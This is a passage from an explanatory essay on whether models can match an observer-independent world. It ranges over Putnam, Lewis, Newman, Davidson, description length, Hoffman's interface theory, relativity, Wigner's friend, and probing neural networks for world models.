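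Lewis also explains where he thinks the argument goes wrong. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because words such as "murder" already refer to something. If people tried to introduce every word at once, by letting the words refer to whatever made their theory true, almost any consistent theory would be true, whether or not it was ideal. Something other than people's theories and intentions must therefore help to fix reference.

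Lewis's own candidate is natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Gold things have something important in common, unlike most arbitrary collections of things. One of his unnatural objects combines the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. People can refer to this object, as Lewis does, but a word doesn't refer to it unless something else strongly favours that interpretation. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between assigning natural things to words and making people's theories true. "Cat" therefore refers to cats rather than to some mixture of cats and cherries.

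Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis thinks that physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Being a cat is a less natural property, because defining "cat" in terms of those properties would take a very long chain of definitions. An arbitrary class of objects is less natural still, because it would need a far longer chain. Sider applies the same idea to the phrase "there is", and holds that some of its possible meanings are more natural than others.

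Natural properties, if they exist, would provide an answer to Putnam's argument and support Armstrong's reply to Miller that some mistakes about the weather count for more than others. But this solution requires strong assumptions about the world. As van Fraassen describes it in *Putnam's Paradox*, classes must be real, and some must be natural and others arbitrary. Putnam called Lewis's talk of special classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Williams (2005) accepts that the proposal has independent motivation but argues that it has severe limitations. Yet it is also hard to accept that no classes are natural, because a chemist who sorts metals into gold and silver seems to have found a difference that was already there.

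Putnam later changed his mind. In 2015 he wrote that *Realism and Reason*, the essay in which he had argued that an ideal theory can't be false, was wrong. He now held that truth isn't the same as what people would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions, and that some statements that belong in our best theory may be false without anyone being able to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that statements about the past influenced him, because he had come to think it a mistake to make their truth depend on what people could settle in the future. By the time of Raatikainen's article, he had given up his earlier view of truth but still defended conceptual relativity. Conceptual relativity doesn't depend on the model-theoretic argument, since Ernie and Maxi can count differently even if "coin" refers unambiguously to coins.

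### Newman's objection

Lewis notes that the mathematician Max Newman anticipated Putnam's argument in 1928. Newman was arguing against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. On this view, people can know the pattern of relations among physical things, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. For example, someone who hears three bells ring in turn could infer that there are three physical events and that some relation puts them in an order.

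Newman objected that this says almost nothing. Take any three things, such as a spoon, a sparrow and a shoe, and define a relation by listing the pairs it holds between:

- the spoon and the sparrow
- the sparrow and the shoe
- the spoon and the shoe.

This relation has the same pattern as "rang before" among the three bells. The same method works for any pattern and any collection of the right size. We pair each item in the pattern with a member of the collection, and say that the new relation holds between two members whenever the original one holds between their partners. So if we know only that some relation among physical things has a certain structure, we know nothing about those things except that there are enough of them for that structure.

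Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman. He could have replied that he meant a real relation, such as one event being earlier than another, and not an arbitrary list of pairs. But then he would have been claiming to know something about the relation besides its structure.

The objection also limits what people can mean when they call a model accurate. Suppose an engineer says that her heating model is accurate because some quantities in the building have the structure its equations describe. With enough quantities, and no limit on how she may define relations between them, this would be true of any consistent model. She has to specify which quantity each number stands for and which relations the equations describe. Researchers who look for concepts inside AI systems have to avoid the same mistake.

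### Schemes that nobody can translate

Ernie and Maxi can easily understand each other, but some thinkers have claimed that people from different cultures or scientific eras have conceptual schemes so different that nobody can translate between them. If so, there might be no way to compare the accuracy of these people's models.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked this claim in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He equated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so two schemes would differ only if people couldn't translate one language into the other. He then considered complete and partial failures of translation.

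Davidson argued that if we can't translate any of a group's sentences, we have no good reason to think that the group has a different conceptual scheme, or even that its noises are a language. In his view, for a scheme to fit the world just means that it is largely true, and we can't separate our idea of truth in a language from our ability to translate it. For example, when we use Tarski's schema to explain what makes "Schnee ist weiß" true, we rely on an English translation. So we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true but impossible to translate.

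In a partial failure, we can translate some sentences but not others. To translate anything, we have to assume that the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings. Davidson imagined a companion who sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but a yawl's rear mast is farther back. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We choose whichever explanation makes better sense of everything else he says. Davidson thought that there is no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in belief, and that partial failures therefore can't establish that people have different schemes either. He also declined to say that everyone shares one scheme, because he thought the idea of a scheme was mistaken.

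Davidson's argument is less convincing about complete failure of translation. Thomas Nagel replied by imagining a community of people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could not translate a textbook on general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that it contained no truths. There could be beings who understand truths that are beyond us, just as we understand truths that are beyond the people in Nagel's example. Davidson is right that we could never give an example of a truth that we can't express, but this doesn't show that there are none.

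His argument doesn't refute conceptual relativity either, because Putnam's two languages are easy to translate into each other. It does count against anyone who says both that two groups disagree about the world and that their claims can't be compared. If we understand another group's claims well enough to know that they conflict with ours, we share a good deal of language with that group and can use it to look for a test.

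### Choosing the shortest description

Carnap counted simplicity among the reasons for adopting a language, and computer science can measure it by the length of the shortest description. If it rained every second day for a thousand days, the record can be shortened to "dry, wet, repeated 500 times". A record with no pattern has no description much shorter than itself. Perhaps we should prefer the concepts that allow the shortest description of the data.

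To make this precise, let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program, written in programming language U, that prints the data x. This depends on the language, but the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all data x:

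|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that runs any program written in V. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that prints x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + 500. An interpreter for U written in V gives a limit in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Since c doesn't depend on x, a difference of 500 bits hardly matters for a record of a billion bits.

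To compare two theories, we can write out each one with the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual data, then find the shortest program that outputs each text. Suppose c is 500 and the programs in language U take 10,000 bits for theory A and 10,300 for theory B. In V, each figure could be up to 500 bits higher or lower, so B might have the shorter program. If B took 12,000 bits in U, A would still be at least 1,000 bits shorter in V. The ranking is certain to stay the same only if the gap in U is more than 2c, which is 1,000 bits here. More data can widen the gap. If A saves one bit a day compared with B, its lead after 1,000 days is too large for a change from U to V to reverse.

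But the theorem puts no limit on how large c can be for different pairs of languages. It also allows people to rig a language in favour of any theory they like. Choose a text, such as an astrologer's account of the weather, and design a language with two rules:

- The program "0" prints the astrologer's text.
- A program that starts with "1" runs the rest of its digits as a program in U.

The astrologer's text now has a one-bit description, and every other text needs at most one bit more than it did in U. We can't exclude this language as artificial just because it takes longer to define than U. As with Miller's words, the length of a definition depends on the language it is written in, and the rigged language's definition could be short when written in the rigged language itself. So we need a reason to prefer one language before we can use brevity to choose between languages.

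Brevity is even less help when two descriptions are easy to translate into each other. A short program can translate between a weather record that uses "rainy" and one that uses Miller's word "minnesotan", however many days the record covers. The shortest programs for the two records therefore differ in length by at most a small fixed amount. The same is true of Ernie's and Maxi's descriptions of a bag of coins, even with more data. Also, no program can calculate K_U(x) for all data, so people have to use ordinary compression programs, which find short descriptions but not necessarily the shortest.

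### Can a choice of concepts be wrong?

In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that requires a body to have cleared other objects from around its orbit. Pluto hasn't, so the number of planets fell from nine to eight without any change in the solar system. The number therefore depends partly on a human decision. But given the new definition, eight is correct, even if most people still think there are nine. A model that puts Pluto on the wrong side of the Sun is inaccurate under either definition.

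So once people have fixed their concepts, the answer needn't depend on opinion. Philosophers still disagree about whether the astronomers' choice of definition could be right or wrong, as a claim about Pluto's position can be. Carnap would call the choice a practical decision, which can be useful or inconvenient but not true. Lewis and Sider could say that one definition comes closer to a natural division among the bodies that orbit the Sun.

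Both sides could give the same reasons for preferring the new definition. Bodies that dominate their orbits have much in common, so classing them together helps us predict how they formed and how they affect their neighbours. Lewis could treat those predictions as evidence that the class is natural, whereas Carnap would treat them only as evidence that the word is useful. Lewis's view has the advantage of explaining why some concepts support successful predictions and others don't. But Carnap can accept that planets resemble one another in these ways and deny only that there is a further fact about which resemblances a language ought to mark.

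The two views have different implications for requests for a complete model of reality. If Putnam is right, a request for a list of every object in an office has no answer until somebody explains what counts as an object. On Sider's view, the request already has an answer, although it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the list should include an object made up of the desk and the lamp.

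## Do perception and physics rule out an observer-independent world?

Donald Hoffman, an American cognitive scientist, thinks that whatever makes people see a desk almost certainly doesn't resemble one. He compares perception to a computer screen. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. The icon is useful because it lets people work without knowing anything about circuits. According to Hoffman's interface theory of perception, natural selection gave people senses that work in the same way, and even space and time may exist only as part of perception.

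*Objects of consciousness*, by Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash, uses the theory to argue that someone who sees a lion really does see one, in the sense that someone with a headache really has a headache. On this theory, something in the objective world triggers the experience, but it almost surely isn't like a lion. Stove's "worst argument in the world" needed the further claim that our forms of perception hide or distort what they present, and Hoffman argues for that claim.

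### Fitness against truth

Natural selection favors accurate senses only if they help an animal survive and breed. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, point out that more of a resource isn't always better, since too much water can kill an animal as well as too little. An animal that can sense only a few levels of water may do better to sense whether the amount is good or bad for it than whether it is large or small.

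Their main result compares two strategies for using the same senses. They illustrate it with three foods that produce two sensations, which we can think of as a sweet smell and a sour one.

| Food | Share of all items | Chance of smelling sweet | Chance of smelling sour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

An animal with the "truth" strategy works out which food each smell most probably comes from, then compares the payoffs of those foods. A sweet item is most probably B and a sour one is most probably C, so the animal chooses sweet, which has an average payoff of 5. An animal with the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the foods that could have produced each smell. It chooses sour, which has an average payoff of 6.6, because the valuable food A makes up one in five sour items but one in thirteen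 sweet items.

The "fitness beats truth" theorem generalises this example. Suppose animals have n possible sensations. Over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is one third for 4 sensations and 98% for 101.

"Truth" is an odd name for the losing strategy, though. Both animals start with the same probabilities about the world, but the loser considers only the most probable food. It assumes that a sour item is C, while the winner uses more of the truth by also taking account of the 20% chance that the item is A. Hoffman's side can answer that the winner needn't calculate any of this, because evolution could build in a preference for sour smells. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) distinguishes cases in which an animal needs a true model to maximise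 its fitness from cases in which a shortcut is enough. The theorem doesn't establish which kind of case is more common.

The 98% figure also depends on how we choose payoffs at random. Prakash and colleagues allow almost arbitrary payoffs, with sudden jumps between similar states of the world. They then count how often both strategies would favour the same sensation, as if the two favourites were unrelated. But slightly saltier water usually has only a slightly different effect on an animal. When similar things have similar payoffs, the most probable state is a better guide to the average payoff, and the strategies may agree far more often.

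### A frog with two needs

Computer simulations further supported the interface theory. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark describe evolutionary games in which perceptions tuned to fitness can drive accurate ones to extinction, but the simulated animals had only one task.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were its only task, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, since neither suits its eggs. But if the frog also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell fresh pools from very salty ones. Seeing pools in order of saltiness would help it with both tasks.

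To test this idea, Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 animals. A resource came in 11 quantities, and each animal saw every quantity as either red or green. They counted an animal's perception as veridical, or true to the world, if the red quantities were all smaller or all larger than the green ones. Each animal made 100 choices, and animals with higher total payoffs tended to leave more offspring, with occasional mutations. After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked which way of seeing was most common.

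With one task, veridical perception won in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman would expect, but it won in 12% with five possible tasks, in more than half with 200, and in 97% with 2,000. With only two tasks whose payoffs barely overlapped, it won all 100 simulations. This is impressive because only about 1% of the possible ways of assigning the two colours are veridical, so both the starting population and the mutations strongly favoured the alternatives.

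The result depends on the animal seeing things the same way whatever it wants to do. If a pool looked different to the frog when it was hungry, the frog could evolve a separate interface for each task. Berke and colleagues think human vision doesn't change with the viewer's goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. But they acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about how far goals affect perception. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez challenges the interface theory differently, giving a family of counterexamples to the claim that useful signals carry little information about objective features of the world.

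These replies block the inference that perception is false because it evolved, but they don't prove that people see the world as it is. Berke's simulated world contains an ordered quantity from the start, and an animal with veridical perception gets only the order right. *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots* (Edelman, 2014) defends a similarly modest view, that perception can be truthful about relations even if it isn't truthful about objects. A frog could be right that one pool is saltier than another without knowing what salt is.

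### Evidence that comes through the senses

Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's scepticism defeats itself. Hoffman relies on evolutionary theory to conclude that no perceived object resembles anything in the objective world. But biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and fruit flies, and if Hoffman's conclusion is true, it is hard to see why anyone should trust that evidence.

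Hoffman's side can treat the argument as conditional. The 2021 version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* assumes that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, then shows that a strategy that makes no such estimate does better. Someone can draw out the consequences of an assumption without believing it. But if the assumption leads to a problem, we still have to decide which claim to reject, and it might be the claim that payoffs are arbitrary or that one task is a good model of an animal's life.

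Another possible defence is Universal Darwinism, the idea that selection works on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, whether or not organisms as we know them exist. Bagwell argues that this defence leads to a fatal dilemma. It is at least incomplete, because an abstract rule about copying has no implications for human eyes unless humans are the product of such copying, and the evidence that they are comes through the senses.

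Even if Hoffman is right about perception, he hasn't shown that there is no observer-independent world. His theorem assigns payoffs to states of the world, and those payoffs determine which animals survive, regardless of what the animals believe. On his view, the world exists independently of us but is nothing like our experience of it. That would make accurate models much harder to build, because people may have the wrong concepts, but there would still be a world for the models to describe.

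### What stays the same for every observer

Space and time are also where physics gives the best-known examples of observer-relative facts. Suppose two lamps are 4 light-seconds apart, where a light-second is the distance light travels in one second, about 300,000 km. For an observer at rest beside the first lamp, the second flashes 5 seconds after the first. Another observer travels from the first lamp towards the second at 0.6 of the speed of light. Einstein's special theory of relativity gives the time t′ and distance x′ between the flashes for her. With time in seconds, distance in light-seconds and speed v as a fraction of the speed of light:

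t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²) = (5 − 0.6 × 4) / 0.8 = 3.25

x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²) = (4 − 0.6 × 5) / 0.8 = 1.25

So the flashes are 5 seconds and 4 light-seconds apart for one observer, and 3.25 seconds and 1.25 light-seconds apart for the other. Neither has made a mistake. But if each squares the time and subtracts the square of the distance, they get the same number:

5² − 4² = 25 − 16 = 9

3.25² − 1.25² = 10.5625 − 1.5625 = 9

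Physicists call this number the squared interval, and its square root is a time that a watch can measure. An observer who travels at 0.8 of the speed of light can pass each lamp just as it flashes. For her, the flashes happen at the same place, so the distance between them is 0 and her watch records √9 = 3 seconds between them. All the other observers can calculate what her watch will record, and they get the same result.

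Examples like this suggest defining the objective as whatever stays the same from every viewpoint. The definition is attractive because it explains how people can discover that something they took for a feature of the world depends on their viewpoint. It also requires them only to compare viewpoints, not to step outside all of them.

It doesn't work as it stands, though, because people have to know which viewpoints to include. Before Einstein, physicists thought that the time between two events was the same for everyone, and the differences are far too small for people in trains and carriages to notice. Agreement can also come from a shared defect. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to nearly everyone, from either side of the room, but a ruler shows that they are equal.

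The definition is also too strict if it implies that everything else is subjective. As with left and right, the time between the flashes has one correct value for a given observer, and a clock at each lamp could record it. Still, a quantity that stays the same for every observer is a good candidate for a property of the events themselves.

### Wigner's friend

In relativity, observers who measure different values can use the equations to convert one value into the other. Quantum theory raises the more serious possibility that something happened for one observer but not for another.

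In quantum mechanics, measuring the spin of a particle such as an electron always gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the particle can be in a superposition, a combination of both. Textbooks give two rules for how it changes. Until someone measures the particle, it changes smoothly and predictably, and a superposition stays a superposition. When someone measures it, the superposition "collapses" at random to one of the two results.

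In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who makes such a measurement inside a sealed laboratory. By the collapse rule, she sees either "up" or "down". But the laboratory and everything in it, including her, also form a physical system, which Wigner leaves undisturbed from outside. By the other rule, that system should now be in a superposition of "the spin is up and she saw up" and "the spin is down and she saw down". This combined state doesn't give her observation a definite value.

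The two descriptions lead to different predictions, which Wigner could in principle test by measuring whether the whole laboratory is in the combined state (Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues, 2019, *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*). He would find that state every time if the laboratory is in it, but only half the time if the friend's measurement has collapsed it to one result or the other. No one is close to being able to make this measurement on a laboratory with a human in it.

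The contradiction disappears if quantum theory fails for things as large as people, or if collapse isn't a physical event. But the second option leaves open whether there is still a fact about what the friend saw.

### The local friendliness theorem

Bong and colleagues proved that, if quantum theory applies to observers and somebody could control them precisely enough, at least one of three assumptions must be false. They call the combination local friendliness:

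- Absoluteness of observed events: when somebody observes something, it is a real single event, and not relative to anything or anyone.
- No superdeterminism: experimenters can choose measurements in a way that is unconnected with what has already happened.
- Locality: a choice made in one place doesn't change the probabilities of results in a distant place that no light signal could have reached.

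A version with one friend shows how the theorem works. A source creates a pair of particles whose quantum states are linked, or "entangled", and sends one to Charlie in a sealed laboratory and the other to Bob, who is far away. Charlie measures his particle and sees "up" or "down". Alice, outside his laboratory, then chooses at random between two actions. She can ask Charlie what he saw, or she can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, erasing his memory, and measure the particle herself in another way. Bob chooses at random between two measurements, M and N. They repeat this many times and record how often their results fit four patterns:

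| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Pattern to count |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Charlie | M | Opposite results |
| Ask Charlie | N | Same result |
| Erase and measure | M | Opposite results |
| Erase and measure | N | Opposite results |

If all three assumptions hold, the probabilities of the four patterns can't add up to more than 3. The proof runs as follows.

1. By absoluteness, Charlie saw one definite result in every run, even if Alice erased it. Take only the runs in which he saw "up".
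2. In these runs, let p be Bob's probability of getting "up" with M, and q his probability of getting "up" with N. By locality, p and q don't depend on what Alice does.
3. When Alice asks, Charlie's answer is "up". The first two patterns in the table then have probabilities 1 − p and q, which add up to 1 + q − p.
4. When Alice erases, she also has some probability of getting "up", which by locality doesn't depend on Bob's choice. Her results can be the opposite of Bob's every time, with both M and N, only if p and q are equal. Any difference between p and q reduces the total for these two patterns from 2 by at least the size of that difference.
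5. All four probabilities therefore add up to at most 1 + (q − p) + 2 − |q − p|, which is never more than 3.
6. The same limit holds for runs in which Charlie saw "down". By the assumption of no superdeterminism, the proportions of "up" and "down" runs don't depend on Alice's and Bob's choices, so the limit holds for all the runs together.

Quantum theory predicts that, with suitable measurements, each pattern can appear about 85% of the time. The total is then 3.41, which exceeds the limit.

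The argument resembles a theorem by the physicist John Bell, and experiments have broken Bell's limits many times. But Bell's theorem needs a further assumption about how distant results can be correlated, and many physicists respond to the experiments by giving up that assumption while keeping locality and free choice. They couldn't do this if an experiment with real observers broke the local friendliness limits. The review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) confirms that local friendliness is the weaker requirement, since some results that break Bell's limits are compatible with it.

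### Is a photon an observer?

Bong and colleagues tested a version with two friends, Charlie and Debbie, and three choices each for Alice and Bob. They used pairs of photons, and each "friend" was the path a photon took. Charlie's "measurement" sent the photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation, the direction in which light vibrates. To "ask" Charlie what he saw, the researchers inserted a mirror that revealed the path. To erase his observation, they removed the mirror and let the two paths rejoin, then measured the polarisation.

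The results broke the local friendliness limits, as quantum theory predicts. They also confirmed that some settings of the equipment break Bell's limits without breaking the local friendliness limits. But the researchers call the experiment only a proof of principle. It also had technical gaps. For example, the two sides were too close together to rule out signals between them.

A photon's path has no memory or thoughts. Somebody who believes that every observation is an absolute event can therefore say that Charlie observed nothing, and that nothing absolute happened until a detector clicked. If an experiment with a certain kind of friend breaks the limits, either one of the assumptions is false or that kind of friend isn't an observer. A human would be a much more convincing observer, but nobody knows how to reverse everything that happened in a human's laboratory.

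Bong and colleagues suggested using an artificial intelligence that runs on a quantum computer, because a programmer could in principle reverse its computation exactly. Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel later developed this into a "thoughtful" version of the theorem. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) sets out its six assumptions, which nobody can consistently accept together. The two technological assumptions are that a digital computer could run a human-level AI and that very large and fast quantum computers are possible. One of the philosophical assumptions is that if another party shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it has thoughts, and the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine.

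According to *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a study of NASA's work in the field, the two sides of the experiment would have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes more than a second to cross that distance, which gives the AI time to have a thought before a signal could arrive. The study estimated that the necessary computer and AI, which did not yet exist, might be feasible within decades. AI has advanced quickly since then, but today's systems run on ordinary computers, which can't be put into the controlled superpositions that the experiment needs.

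Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that human-level ability is the right test of an observer. He thinks the reasons for treating the AI's thoughts as absolutely real apply only if it is conscious. He also argues that the theorem needs a stronger assumption, to rule out different numbers of thinking agents existing at different stages of the experiment. If he is right about consciousness, people would still disagree, even after a successful experiment, about whether the AI was conscious and so counted as an observer.

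### What each interpretation gives up

Physicists have several interpretations of what quantum theory implies about the world. Bong and colleagues sort them by how they would accommodate a result that broke the limits with a real observer.

| Interpretation | What happened when Charlie looked | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Relational quantum mechanics | He got a result relative to himself, but not yet relative to Alice | Absoluteness |
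| QBism | He had an experience that is a result for him; Alice's quantum state expresses her own expectations | Absoluteness |
| Many worlds | Both results occurred, in different branches of the universe | Absoluteness |
| Bohmian mechanics | He got one result, which depends on particle positions that distant events can influence instantly | Locality |

A few physicists would give up the assumption of no superdeterminism instead, but in 2019 Bong and colleagues knew of no superdeterministic theory that reproduced all of quantum theory's predictions. Supporters of objective collapse theories can keep all three assumptions. These theories modify quantum theory so that superpositions collapse before they become as large as an observer, which means Alice could never reverse Charlie's observation. The photon experiment didn't test them.

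So quantum theory doesn't force anyone to give up absolute facts. Some interpretations do give them up, but not all of those make reality subjective. In many worlds, the whole universe has one quantum state, which is the same for everybody, whatever they believe. In relational quantum mechanics, the "observer" can be any physical system, such as a stone, so facts are relative in the way that left and right are. QBism comes closest to making reality subjective, since it treats a measurement result as an experience of the person who makes the measurement, though that person still can't choose which result she gets.

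Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics says about reality. In 2025 the journal *Nature* contacted more than 15,000 researchers for a survey and more than a thousand responded, so the respondents may not be typical. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that the Copenhagen interpretation, which gives measurement a central place, was the most popular. Approaches that treat the quantum state as an observer's knowledge or belief, such as QBism, came second, and many worlds came third. According to Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality* (2025), 47% called the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, a tool, while 36% called it a representation of physical reality. Only 24% were confident that their preferred interpretation was correct.

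Gibney (2025) reports in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* that the physicist Anton Zeilinger said "there is no quantum world" at a meeting marking the centenary of quantum mechanics. But physicists who disagree about this use the same equations, and their interpretations lead to the same predictions for experiments possible with today's technology (The Quantum Insider, *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree What It Means*, 2025).

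### Forecasts for a particular observer

Those shared predictions can be more or less accurate. Suppose Alice and Bob carry out the one-friend experiment with perfect equipment, and quantum theory is right about it. A forecaster who gives each of the four patterns a probability of 85% will have an average Brier penalty of about 0.125. A forecaster who insists on all three local friendliness assumptions has to give the patterns an average probability of no more than 75%, and will have an average penalty of at least 0.136. People can compare the two forecasters using only the results that Alice and Bob have written down, without deciding whether those results are absolute.

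When Alice opens the laboratory and asks Charlie what he saw, quantum theory predicts that her record will match his. It also predicts that two people who read the same office thermometer will agree, and none of the interpretations in the table contradicts this. A claim such as "the air is at 21 °C" may turn out to be relative to some class of observers, but if that class includes everyone who could ever check the claim, this doesn't affect whether the thermometer is accurate.

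Charlie's result in a run that Alice erased is different, because he could score a forecast about it while he still remembered it, but nobody could afterwards. If relational quantum mechanics or QBism is right, "Charlie saw up" was never a fact for Alice in that run. A model that listed a single result for everyone would then have no fact for that entry to match, and the objector would be right about that entry.

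## How can one tell whether an AI system's internal model matches the world?

A forecaster's past accuracy doesn't show that their method will work in a new climate, and the same is true of an AI system. The system's predictions may stay accurate when circumstances change if they come from an internal model that matches the world, but may not if they come from rules of thumb that happened to work on the training data.

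Researchers call these internal models world models, but they don't agree on what the phrase means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with limited computing power. The team contrasts people who want a world model mainly to interpret the present with people who judge it by how well it predicts the future. A program can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it might generate a very realistic video of a robot's next few seconds but be useless for controlling the robot, because it loses track of whatever is out of view.

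### From a living room to a floor plan

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition that researchers can test on neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple calculations, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. It involves four things:

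- the world, w, which is the actual living room with the robot in it
- the observation, α(w), which is the image from the robot's camera
- the network's state, f(α(w)), which is the list of activations that the network computes from the image on the way to its commands for the motors
- a simplified picture of the world, which is the robot's position on a floor plan.

The network contains a world model if a simple function g turns the activations into the right position on the floor plan. That position must also be a simple function φ of the room itself. In symbols, for every state of the room:

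φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

A person can therefore locate the robot on the floor plan in two ways. She can measure where the robot is and mark the spot, or she can run the network on the camera image and apply g to the activations. If both methods give the same spot wherever the robot goes, the activations contain a model of its position. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, and a rough match may mean that the model explains only part of what the network does.

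The definition concerns what happens inside a network, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table. It would never make a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

### Keeping the definition from being empty

If g can be any function, every network has a world model. For example, g could return the third decimal place of one activation, and φ could be defined as whatever feature of the room produces that digit. The equation then holds automatically, because φ is defined to equal the right-hand side. Newman showed in a similar way that, for any given structure, a relation with that structure always exists.

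A very complicated g causes a different problem. Suppose the activations copy the camera image, and g is a sophisticated program that finds the robot in the image. The equation holds even though g, rather than the network, locates the robot. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from classes of simple functions that researchers choose in advance. A common choice for g is a linear function, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Researchers use the term "probe" for a simple function fitted to a network's activations.

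It is harder to say which functions of the world are simple. A mathematician can describe every state of a board game exactly, but nobody has a mathematical description of a living room or a person's mood. For such cases, Li and colleagues instead use functions that people can describe in terms they understand. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its activations tracked whether the reviewer's feelings were positive or negative. Here φ is the sentiment label that a person gives the review after reading it.

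Li and colleagues concede that this class of functions is vague, since nobody can list its members. It also brings human concepts back into the definition, though choosing the concept "positive review" doesn't determine whether an activation rises and falls with it. A more serious limitation is that a network could model the world accurately with concepts that people don't have and wouldn't think to look for.

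Three further conditions exclude uninteresting cases:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can find it in the network's input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can find it in the network's output.
- It is causal if changing it inside the network changes some aspect of the output in a predictable way.

Networks fail the first condition more easily than one might expect. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of geography, so a probe that finds places in the right positions inside a language model may only have found structure that was already in the data. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, even a single quantity is enough to reconstruct the structure of a system with n dimensions, given 2n + 1 successive readings of it.

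The second condition excludes a network whose task is to report sentiment, because finding sentiment inside it would be no surprise. Radford's network met the third condition. When the researchers fixed the activation at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and at 1 it wrote positive ones. Without a test like this, researchers could find a world model that has no effect on the network's output. For general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues suspect that researchers can hope to find at most a "local" world model, one that works only for some kinds of situation.

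### Othello boards and routes through a city

The definition grew out of experiments with probes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained on records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on a 64-square board. The network received only lists of moves, but a probe could recover the board from its activations. Later researchers found that the network also relied on various brittle rules of thumb, and that probes gave different results depending on whether they labeled tiles as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's. As with Miller's words for the weather, anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other.

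Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks on games, logic puzzles and navigation. Their measures draw on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states, which implies that two histories lead to the same state only if the same continuations are possible after both. For example, if two routes through a city end at the same corner, every onward route possible after one must be possible after the other. A network that allows a left turn after the first route but not after the second doesn't have a coherent map. The networks did well on existing tests, but the new measures showed that their implied world models were much less coherent than they had appeared. The networks could also fail on slightly different tasks.

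### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, on which the force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position in a sequence. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

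The network predicted new solar systems extremely well. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² > 0.9999). When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

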